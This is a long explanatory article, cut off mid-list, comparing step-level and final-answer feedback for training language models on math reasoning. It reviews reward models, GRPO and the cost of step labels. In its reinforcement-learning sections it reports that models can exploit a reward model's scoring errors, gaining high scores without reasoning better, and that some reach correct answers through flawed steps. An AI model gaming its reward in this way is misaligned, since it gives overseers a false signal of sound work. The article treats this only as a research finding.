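# Supervising reasoning steps or final answers, and comparing alternative steps

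## What can feedback on multi-step reasoning be attached to?

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model that solves problems in several written steps. Outcome supervision depends only on the final result. For example, a program might compare the final number with an answer key. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Researchers use both to pick the best solution from a batch and to train the model, and they disagree about when the extra detail of step-level feedback is worth the extra work.

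In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on reasoning steps and feedback on final answers in a natural-language task, grade-school word problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) followed with a stronger model and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In mathematics, feedback on final answers takes almost no effort because a program can check them. Lightman and colleagues had no comparably simple way to automate feedback on steps, so they had people read solutions line by line.

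One problem from their labelling interface will serve as a running example. A fraction's denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator. If the numerator is x, the denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). Expanding gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. The fraction is 14/35, which equals 2/5.

### How a model writes a solution

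A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, then software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it. A model that has learned to reason in writing produces many lines this way before it states an answer. Because the draws are random, the same model can write quite different solutions to the same problem.

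Uesato and colleagues treat the model as a policy, a rule that takes the problem and the steps so far and produces a whole next step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe the same setup in reinforcement learning terms, where the text so far is the state and the next step is the action.

Now stop the model just after it has written "5x = 2(3x − 7)". The problem plus everything up to that line is the prefix. Different next steps that could follow the same prefix are siblings, and three of them look like this:

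```
5x = 2(3x - 7)
 ├── A:  5x = 6x - 14     leads to x = 14
 ├── B:  5x = 6x - 7      leads to x = 7
 └── C:  so x is even     bracket still to expand
```

Step A expands the bracket correctly. Step B does not multiply the 7 by 2, and unless a later step corrects this, the solution ends at x = 7, which would make the fraction 7/14. Step C is true, since 5x is twice a whole number and 5 is odd, but it leaves the equation unchanged.

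The model might also write "5x = 6x + 14, so x = 14". This contains two sign errors. Expanding the bracket gives −14, not +14, and the equation as written would give x = −14. The errors cancel, so the answer matches the key. A solution with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step has a trace error. Uesato and colleagues measured trace errors separately because models do make them and a check on final answers cannot catch them.

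### Ranking solutions

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the uses of step-level feedback into guiding a model's output at the time of use and training the model by reinforcement learning. Feedback on final answers can be used in the same two ways.

In the simplest case, best-of-N, the model writes N solutions to one problem, a scorer ranks them, and the user keeps the top one. A new problem comes with no answer key, so the scorer is usually a reward model, a second language model trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues had a program mark sampled solutions right or wrong by their final answers, then trained the ORM to predict the mark. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. It reads the problem and the solution up to that step and returns a number, commonly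 between 0 and 1.

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. They also tried using the lowest step score. Multiplication penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, so a long solution can lose to a short one even if none of its steps is more doubtful.

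An ORM can also produce a score after every step. Uesato and colleagues trained one that did, and they labelled each step by whether the full solution ended in the right answer. It differs from a PRM in what the labels record. For the solution with two sign errors, the ORM's label is "correct" at every line, while the PRM's label is "incorrect" from the first sign error onwards, because Uesato and colleagues labelled the PRM's steps by whether all the steps so far were right.

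Scores on unfinished solutions can also guide beam search, in which the software keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps from each, and continues with only the highest-scoring results. With a good scorer, the search would discard step B before the model continued from it.

### Training the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce solutions from a collection. Uesato and colleagues count this as process-based when people wrote the solutions out in full, since the model then imitates every step. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes its own solutions, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The program would keep a solution with the double sign error because its final answer is correct.

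Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two outputs to the same input with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. The two outputs can be whole solutions to a problem or single steps, such as A and B, that continue the same partial solution.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes solutions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the solutions that earned more. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes both outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, where it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward is a reward model's score at each token that ends a step, and zero at every other token.

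A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of G solutions to one problem, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. Each solution then gets a number relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update makes the tokens of above-average solutions more probable and those of below-average solutions less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per problem than related methods, because it scores each solution against the others for the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 16 solutions per problem to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For reasoning problems such as mathematics and code, the basic reward combined a check on the final answer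 with a check on the format.

For example, a group of four solutions to the fraction problem might include one that goes through step A, one that goes through C and then A, one that makes the two sign errors, and one that goes through B. The first three reach 14 and get a reward of 1, while the last gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three solutions that reach 14 each get about +0.58, and the one through B gets −1.73. The solution with the sign errors is therefore reinforced as much as the clean one.

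Every token also gets its solution's number, so training makes the correct opening lines of the fourth solution less likely along with its mistake. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a group whose solutions all earn the same reward gives no learning signal, because every difference from the mean is zero. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO. A PRM scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end.

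### Step value and advantage

The "advantage" Aᵢ in GRPO compares whole solutions to a problem. In discussions of sibling steps, the word has its older, more general reinforcement learning meaning, which applies to a single step.

It rests on the idea of a rollout, a completion that a model samples from a given prefix through to a final answer. If 100 rollouts continue from step A and 90 of them reach 14, the estimated value of step A is 0.9. In symbols, Q(s, a) is the chance that rollouts from prefix s followed by step a end in the correct answer. V(s) is the value of the prefix itself, the average of Q over all the next steps the policy might write, weighted by how often it writes them. The advantage of a step is the difference:

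A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage, written A in the formula, is how much better the step is than the policy's average next step from the same point. This A is unrelated to the label of step A. Suppose, for example, that the policy writes only the three siblings in the tree, with the invented frequencies and values below.

| Next step | How often the policy writes it | Value Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
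| A: 5x = 6x − 14 | 60% | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| B: 5x = 6x − 7 | 20% | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| C: so x is even | 20% | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The prefix has a value of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70. Step B still has a little value because models sometimes go back and fix a mistake. Step C has an advantage of zero because the model was 70% likely to succeed both before and after writing it.

Setlur and colleagues point out that this before-and-after reading holds generally. Adding a step to a prefix involves no chance, so the value of a prefix equals the value of the last step in it. The advantage of a new step is therefore the change it makes to the probability of success. They call this change progress.

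All of these numbers depend on the policy that produces the rollouts. A much stronger model might reach 14 from all three siblings, including B. Its rollouts would then give A, B and C the same value and an advantage of zero, even though the algebra would be unchanged.

### Three meanings of a good step

A step can be good because it is valid (it contains no mistake), useful (it moves the solution forward), or likely to succeed (the model is likely to get the right answer from there). These properties are easy to confuse. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish validity from utility, and find that "utility" is used to mean both progress along a correct solution and the probability of ending at the correct answer.

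Step A is good in every sense. Step C is valid but close to useless, and its fairly high value of 0.70 comes entirely from the prefix. The line "5x = 6x + 14" is plainly invalid, but its value depends on the model that continues from it. A model that is careless with signs might turn it into x = 14 fairly often, say in three rollouts out of eight, which would give the line a value of about 0.4. A more careful model would carry the equation through to x = −14, so the same line would have a value near zero unless the model went back and found the error.

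Different PRM projects have chosen different targets. Uesato and colleagues had raters look for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution, so their labels mostly reflect validity. Lightman and colleagues had raters consider both correctness and progress. A "positive" step was correct and made progress, a "neutral" step was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and everything else was "negative". Step C would be neutral. They left the decision about whether to count neutral steps as good or bad until test time.

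*Math-Shepherd* (2023), by contrast, defines the quality of a step as its potential to reach the correct answer and estimates that from rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that this turns a PRM into a value model. They say a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will come out right. One common labeling rule, which they tested with eight rollouts per step, marks a step as correct if at least one rollout reaches the answer. Under this rule, the step "5x = 6x + 14", with three successes out of eight, is marked as correct.

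Setlur and colleagues disagree with rewarding steps for correctness as such. They use step rewards to get more final answers right, and a model may need to write trivial or repetitive lines before it finds a right answer, so they reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Two papers can therefore both report results for "a PRM" when their models were trained to predict quite different things.

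Even "valid" can be divided further. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish groundedness, whether a step fits the facts in the question (a denominator of 7x − 3 would fail), from coherence, whether earlier steps have supplied what it relies on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes validity, whether a trace is a sound line of reasoning, from faithfulness, whether it reflects what the model relied on internally to get its answer, so a flawless derivation of x = 14 could still be unfaithful.

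### Where one step ends and the next begins

These definitions don't specify how much text makes up a step. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, so each line in their data is one step. For models that write more freely, most researchers split the text at blank lines (two newline characters in a row). *TRACES* (2026) reviews the alternatives and finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also splits at blank lines, but acknowledges that such rules have had little direct testing.

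The blank-line rule depends on formatting habits that models learn from their training data. A model that uses single line breaks, or few breaks, has fewer and longer steps for the same reasoning. *TRACES* counted steps with this kind of rule for several models. On grade-school problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 14 steps, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 40. On problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 469 steps of about 28 tokens each. Steps this short often hold less than a full thought, and there are too many to label by hand for more than a few problems.

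Other rules try to follow the reasoning more closely:

- *Reasoning Jury* (2026) accepts a blank line as a boundary only when it follows the end of a sentence, which copes better with code and long algebra.
- *StepWiser* (2025) gives a language model written instructions for cutting solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, and uses the results to train models that mark off their own chunks.
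- *AdaptiveStep* (2025) places boundaries at tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability, on the theory that these are the points where it faced a real choice.

A solution can also be divided by simple counting. Xi and colleagues needed intermediate points in worked solutions from which a model could resume. They used line breaks where available and evenly spaced positions otherwise.

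When a model uses tools, for instance to run a search or a program, each call is a natural step because it has a clear start and returns a result. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach with a supervisor model that calls other AI agents, basing part of the supervisor's reward on which agents it calls. Researchers still have to decide where a step begins, because the reasoning before a call can count as part of the call or as several separate steps.

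Where a solution is divided into steps can change the feedback. Written on one line, "5x = 6x + 14, so x = 14" is a single step that follows a true equation and ends in a true statement, and nearly every rollout from its end will reach 14. If the line is split at the comma, the first half is a false equation with a much lower value. A rater who reads closely will catch the error either way, but a label computed from rollouts may reveal it only after the split. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs abandoned experiments from the DeepSeek-R1 project, DeepSeek dropped process reward models partly because it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.

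## Do step-supervised models do better than answer-supervised ones?

"Better" can mean that more final answers are right, that more steps are right, or that the feedback costs less to produce. Step-level feedback has worked best for training scorers, which choose among finished solutions. Results are more mixed when it is used as a reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the solutions.

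### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Their most answer-based method, which they call reinforcement learning on the final answer, started from a prompt with five worked examples. They then ran five rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with 96 solutions to each training problem, and kept the best version of the model. Apart from the five examples, the model never saw a solution written by a person. At the other extreme, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the dataset's full human-written solutions.

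In the main tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the imitation-trained model did slightly better. It got 22.3% of the problems wrong when a majority vote over the final answers selected the solution, against 23.5% for the answer-trained model. When an ORM's scores selected the solution, the figures were 14.8% and 16.6%. The answer-trained model did better when each model gave only one answer, always choosing the most probable next token, with 36.4% wrong against 41.1%. It also needed much less labelling, because a final answer takes one to four tokens while a written solution takes hundreds.

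The researchers measured trace errors by having people read solutions with correct final answers, from 200 problems for each model. The table gives the average over raters. The lower end of each range counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the upper end counts solutions in which either did.

| Training | What picks the solution | Wrong final answers | Trace errors | Range across raters |
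|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then training on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% to 31.7% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% to 18.0% |
| Prompt, then training on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% to 22.8% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% to 8.3% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% to 6.5% |
| Imitation, then training on final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5% to 6.9% |
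| Prompt, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6% to 8.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 6.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% to 7.1% |

The models with similar final-answer scores differed much more in their steps. One problem was to find how many face masks someone who uses six a day needs every two days. The answer-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the right answer.

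The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Of the roughly 200 solutions behind the 12.4% figure, both raters found an error in about four, and at least one rater found an error in about 46. For the model trained against a PRM, the equivalent numbers are about one and 14. Both measures favour the PRM-trained model, but the errors that both raters found come from only about five solutions across the two models.

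Uesato and colleagues summarise their result as a trace error of 12.4% at best for models trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. The 12.4% is the best figure only for models that started from the prompt. A model that first imitated the steps in human solutions and then trained on final answers alone had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM picked its solutions.

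Training on final answers also seems to have taught the ORM to judge steps. On steps that raters had labelled, its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare. The fraction problem suggests another reason. When the ORM has read only as far as "5x = 2(3x − 7)", it has no information about whether step A or step B comes next. That line is labelled "correct" in some solutions and "incorrect" in others, so the best the ORM can do is give it a fairly high score. A visible algebra mistake predicts a wrong final answer much more reliably.

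An ORM can give a model some of the benefit of step labels without anyone labelling steps. The prompt-started model had a trace error of 5.5% when trained against an ORM, compared with 12.4% when trained against a direct check on the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so an ORM that learns to predict right answers has to learn something about right steps.

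The near tie between the ORM and the PRM in the table is weak evidence about step labels, because the PRM was partly an ORM to begin with. The researchers had only 1,560 rated solutions for training the PRM, so they started it from the ORM's parameters.

Correct steps had a practical benefit even for users who only want the answer. The researchers let their systems decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. Errors on the remaining questions fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for the imitation-trained model with a PRM, and about threefold for the model trained only on answers. This is possibly because a reward model can score solutions more reliably when right answers usually come with right steps, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

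### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues had far more step labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. They used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K's, and built their models from GPT-4. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, and they tested which scorer was better at picking a correct one. They did no reinforcement learning.

The PRM picked a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 generated solutions to each. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. A program graded each chosen solution by its final answer, so these results do not show how often the PRM chose a solution with a trace error.

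The comparison was also not a fair test of the two kinds of labels, because the scorers trained on different solutions and the ORM's labels contained errors. The ORM trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set more than ten times larger than the PRM's. The PRM trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, which the researchers chose because labeling them would be informative. The errors in the ORM's labels arose because a program that checks final answers marks a solution like the one with two sign errors as correct.

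Fixing both problems with human labellers would have cost too much. The researchers instead used their large PRM as a substitute labeller and trained much smaller scorers on its judgments. Every small scorer saw the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem. Only the labels differed:

- One scorer learned from the large PRM's judgment of each step, up to the first mistake.
- One learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution.
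- One learned from an automatic check of the final answer.

At every amount of training data, the scorer trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than the two trained on whole-solution labels. Of those two, the one trained on the PRM's verdicts did better than the one trained on the answer check, presumably because the PRM detected bad reasoning behind correct answers.

The most informative comparison is between the two scorers trained on the large PRM's labels. When a solution is correct, both kinds of label indicate that every step is fine. When a solution is wrong, both indicate that it contains a mistake, but only the step labels show where the first one is. The step-trained scorer's advantage must come from this information about location. Lightman and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning blame. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere,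 so learning that one more of them failed is not very informative. A remaining weakness of the comparison is that the labels came from a PRM, and another PRM may learn them more easily than it would learn a person's.

They also tested the large scorers on 234 questions (the text of the paper gives 224) from recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen in training. Each scorer picked one of 100 solutions to each question. The PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The ORM's small lead over the vote came entirely from the AMC mathematics contests, where it scored 49.1% against the vote's 32.8%. It did worse than the vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. The PRM came first on all four sets of exams.

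These results seem to contradict the near tie on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of step-level data. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which roughly matches the earlier study. With more solutions labelled step by step, process supervision did better. They also used harder problems and stronger models, although the small-scale results suggest that the benefit does not require a large model.

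The absolute scores are now only of historical interest. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, scored 95.9% on the same paper's MATH-500 test set at the first attempt. This shows that a model can become very good at these problems without feedback on its steps. It isn't evidence about which labels make a better scorer, because the training was different and on a much larger scale.

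### Tool use

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared a PRM with an ORM on 485 tasks that require several tool calls in sequence and have answers checked by people. The researchers trained both scorers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using data labelled by GPT-4o. Each scorer picked one solution from 30.

For solutions written by the ordinary Llama model, the PRM's choice was right 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on good examples of tool use and repeated the test. The PRM's choice was right 60.25% of the time, which they report as an 11-point lead, implying about 49% for the ORM. The PRM also did better when both were trained on smaller portions of the data.

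These leads depend heavily on how the step scores become one score for the whole solution. Nath and colleagues got their 60.25% by taking the highest step score. The other rules gave much worse results with the same PRM:

| How the step scores are combined | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

With the product rule, which worked best for Lightman and colleagues, the PRM would have lost to the ORM by more than 20 points. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the minimum penalise any wrong step, even if the model later recovers from it. Models with tools routinely follow a failed search with a better one. The product also favours short solutions. The highest step score tends to come late in a solution, when there is already evidence of whether the task is going well, so it reflects how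 the attempt turned out more than whether every step was right. Nath and colleagues compared the rules on the same benchmark they report results for, so the 60.25% may be somewhat inflated.

The PRM's accuracy also depended on how a step was defined. The best version scored each thought together with its tool call and the returned result. Leaving out the returned result lowered accuracy to 55.43%. Scoring the thought, the choice of tool and the tool's input separately lowered it to 49.48%, about the same as the ORM's. The finer division gave the PRM more labels, but the researchers suspect these labels were noisier. As in the MATH study, they did no reinforcement learning and did not measure whether the chosen solutions had sound steps.

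### Using the scores as rewards

A scorer that is good at choosing from finished solutions may still be a poor source of rewards. Reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the solutions to earn higher scores, so the scorer's errors can affect what the model learns, whereas best-of-N leaves that model unchanged.

Early results favoured learned scorers as rewards. In the GSM8K study, models trained against an ORM or a PRM got more answers right than models trained directly on the answer check. For example, after imitation, training against the ORM reduced the error on single answers to 31.2%, lower than the 34.4% with the PRM, which was trained on step labels, and the 35.0% with the answer check.

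*DeepSeekMath* compared the outcome and process versions of GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the process version did better on two mathematics benchmarks. Both versions used scores from a trained reward model instead of checking the answer directly. The experiment therefore supports giving a learned scorer's feedback at each step rather than once at the end. It does not test whether step scores work better than checked answers, and developers of later reasoning models had to choose between those two.

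DeepSeek made the opposite choice for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*. It used rules to check answers and avoided neural reward models for both steps and answers. The company gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. Steps are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a model under training will learn to get high scores from a PRM without reasoning better, so the PRM has to be retrained, which complicates the rest of the process. DeepSeek accepts that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and can help guide a search, but says the gains in its large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computing.

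This evidence comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for a matching model trained with a PRM, and it says that its failed attempts do not prove that the approach cannot work. It does show how much training on answers can raise accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That score measures only final answers, and DeepSeek did not report a trace error rate.

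The GSM8K study and DeepSeek's experience may conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues ran at most five rounds of training, and they kept the same reward model throughout for the models that started from imitation. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps. A reward model that makes some scoring errors can be useful for a few rounds but harmful over thousands of steps, because the model being trained has more opportunity to exploit those errors.

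DeepSeek did reward some qualities of the reasoning text, but not the correctness of individual steps. For the final R1 model, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A separate reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning along with the answer.

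DeepSeek's account describes one company's decision about a model from January 2025, so it isn't evidence of what other leading laboratories do in 2026. Researchers inside technology companies, including those at Tencent's AI laboratory, have continued to study step rewards.

### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more direct tests in *Save the Good Prefix*. They trained three Qwen3 models with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, and with three methods that also used step-level feedback.

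The first method, Mixed, averages a PRM's step scores and combines the result with the reward for a correct answer. The second, RTS, gives a wrong solution partial credit based on how many steps come before its first mistake. Both methods reduce step-level information to one number for the whole solution, so every token in it still gets the same feedback.

The team's method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the PRM only on solutions with wrong answers, and only to find the first mistake. Steps before that mistake earn a partial reward, and the rest earn nothing. The team reasons that researchers can test directly whether a PRM finds the first mistake, but nobody can say whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

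The group of four solutions to the fraction problem shows the difference from GRPO, which penalised every line of the failed solution equally. Suppose that half of that solution's tokens come before the mistake and earn VPPO's partial reward of 0.5. The average reward per token is then 0.25 for that solution and 1 for each of the others, and the mean for the group is 0.81. VPPO subtracts this mean but does not divide by the standard deviation:

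- Tokens in the correct solutions get 1 − 0.81 = +0.19.
- Tokens before the mistake get 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31.
- Tokens from the mistake onwards get 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

Training still makes the correct opening lines less likely, but the effect is much smaller than on the mistake. For more capable models, the team recommends raising negative numbers before the mistake to zero, so that training no longer makes those lines less likely. If all four solutions had failed, GRPO would have given the model nothing to learn from, while VPPO could still have reinforced the correct openings.

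The next table gives the average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each question.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking mode | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Mixed did worse than answer-only training on all three models. RTS did worse on two and almost the same on the third. VPPO did better on all three, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Any gain from these forms of step feedback was small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning itself.

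The benefit was also uneven. About two-thirds of VPPO's advantage on the 8-billion-parameter model came from one contest, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. VPPO was slightly behind GRPO on two of the other benchmarks. It led GRPO by 2.5 to 6.6 points when the models had 128 attempts at each AIME problem and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. This fits the idea that VPPO preserves promising approaches that GRPO would discourage.

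The team gives some evidence that failed solutions contain useful material. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average the correct opening made up about a third of the steps. The team also looked at AIME problems that a model had failed 32 times in a row. On 8 of the 30 problems in the set, the model succeeded at least once after restarting from the correct opening of a failed attempt. However, each opening got 32 new continuations, so some of these successes may reflect the many extra attempts.

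VPPO does nothing about trace errors, because it never applies the PRM to a solution with a correct answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues report answer accuracy but do not measure whether the steps improved. Their result is about using step information to get more answers right, which is a different goal from getting the reasoning right.

Other comparisons from 2026 suggest that the details of a method matter more than whether it uses step feedback. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares methods on Qwen mathematics models. Two methods that it classes as process-supervised started from the same model and averaged 39.1% and 43.6% over four benchmarks. This 4.5-point gap is larger than VPPO's lead over GRPO on any of its three models.

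*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that models rewarded only for the final answer got worse at abductive tasks, which require inferring an explanation from observations. The researchers trained models on logic tasks with a reward that combined the final answer with a score for how well the written reasoning matched a trace, and they varied the weight on each part. Moving 20% of the weight from the answer to the trace score was enough to restore performance on abductive tasks. The study's main comparisons count an answer as correct only if the process also passes a check, so its scores measure sound reasoning more closely than ordinary accuracy does. A score based on matching a trace may also be harder to game than a PRM's score.

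Surveys differ on how much PRMs help reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues say that PRMs make credit assignment more stable and learning faster. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that PRMs are often better than ORMs at selecting solutions and guiding searches, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and that answer-level rewards can beat them. Tencent's results fit the second view better, since two of the three ways of using a PRM did not consistently improve on GRPO. *VeriGate* assumes that process supervision is useful and focuses on how to add it without losing the reliability of a checked answer.

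### What step feedback costs

Step feedback has costs at several stages, and studies usually report only some of them.

The GSM8K study had step labels for 1,560 solutions after the researchers removed about 20% of the data for quality reasons. Lightman and colleagues got more useful labels for the same effort by choosing which solutions to show labellers. In their small-scale experiments, a PRM trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions needed about 2.6 times less data than one trained on random solutions. A model produced the labels in those experiments, so the estimate covers savings in data, not in hours of human work.

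Running the scorer also takes time. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that using a 7-billion-parameter PRM increased the time for each training step by only about 10% over GRPO. Another team had already trained the PRM, so this figure leaves out the labelling and training needed to build it. A generative scorer, which writes a critique before it gives a score, is usually slower.

A PRM also needs upkeep, because as a model improves, its solutions become less like the ones the PRM learned from. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model on the current model's solutions during training, and Liu, Xu and colleagues count long-term maintenance among the main obstacles to using reward models in practice. The scale of modern training makes upkeep harder. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions (512 in each of 10,400 training steps), roughly 70 times as many as Lightman and colleagues'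 labellers had read. People could have labelled only a tiny fraction of them, so any step rewards would have had to come from a learned scorer or another automatic method.

Step feedback can also make solutions longer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares rewards for steps and answers in small language models, warns that step rewards can encourage long or unnecessary reasoning unless something else limits the length. In Tencent's experiments, a first version of VPPO led the model to split its work into many more steps, because each correct step before the mistake added to the reward. The team reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the work before the mistake.

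## Is answer-only feedback weaker in principle?

Experiments compare particular training methods, so they can't show whether a better method would get the same results from final answers alone. Theorists study that question through credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps made a solution succeed or fail.

### How much information a verdict carries

In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit. If a labeller instead marks the first error in a ten-step solution, there are eleven possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error", so the label carries at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits.

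A verdict reaches its maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If p is the chance of a right answer, the average information is:

bits per verdict = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies this formula to groups of eight attempts. A group with four successes gives 1 bit per attempt, while a group with one success gives about 0.54. On a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, this falls to 0.08, because "wrong" was nearly certain in advance. A "right" is very informative, but the model fails about 99 times for each one. If the first errors are spread evenly across the ten steps, their position still gives an average of about 3.4 bits per attempt, roughly 40 times as much as the right-or-wrong verdict.

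Training on verdicts works very well, even though this argument seems to imply that it shouldn't. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model gets feedback on every token in ordinary pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it often gets a single right-or-wrong reward for a solution that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Reinforcement learning may work partly because it uses so many solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training solutions, for example, could have supplied up to 5.3 million bits of information. It may also work because a pretrained model can already write most of the steps it needs and only has to learn when to use them.

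Bits per solution are also a poor guide to cost. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares how many labelled solutions it takes to train a verifier, a model that checks reasoning, using step labels or answer labels. If the steps are not redundant, step labels reduce the number of solutions needed by a factor that grows like n/ln(n), where n is the number of steps. That factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. But each 20-step solution needs 20 step labels instead of one answer label, so the total number of labels would be about three times higher. Step labels would save money only if each one cost less than a third as much as an answer label, or if solutions were expensive to produce.

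### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that the gap in principle is much smaller than it looks. They start with a fixed collection of solutions, each with only a total score, and convert it into data with a reward for every step:

1. Split the solutions into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function whose sums best match the total scores. "Best" means least squares, the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and actual totals.
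3. Use that function to assign a reward to every step in the second half.
4. Train on the second half with any offline reinforcement learning method that expects step rewards.

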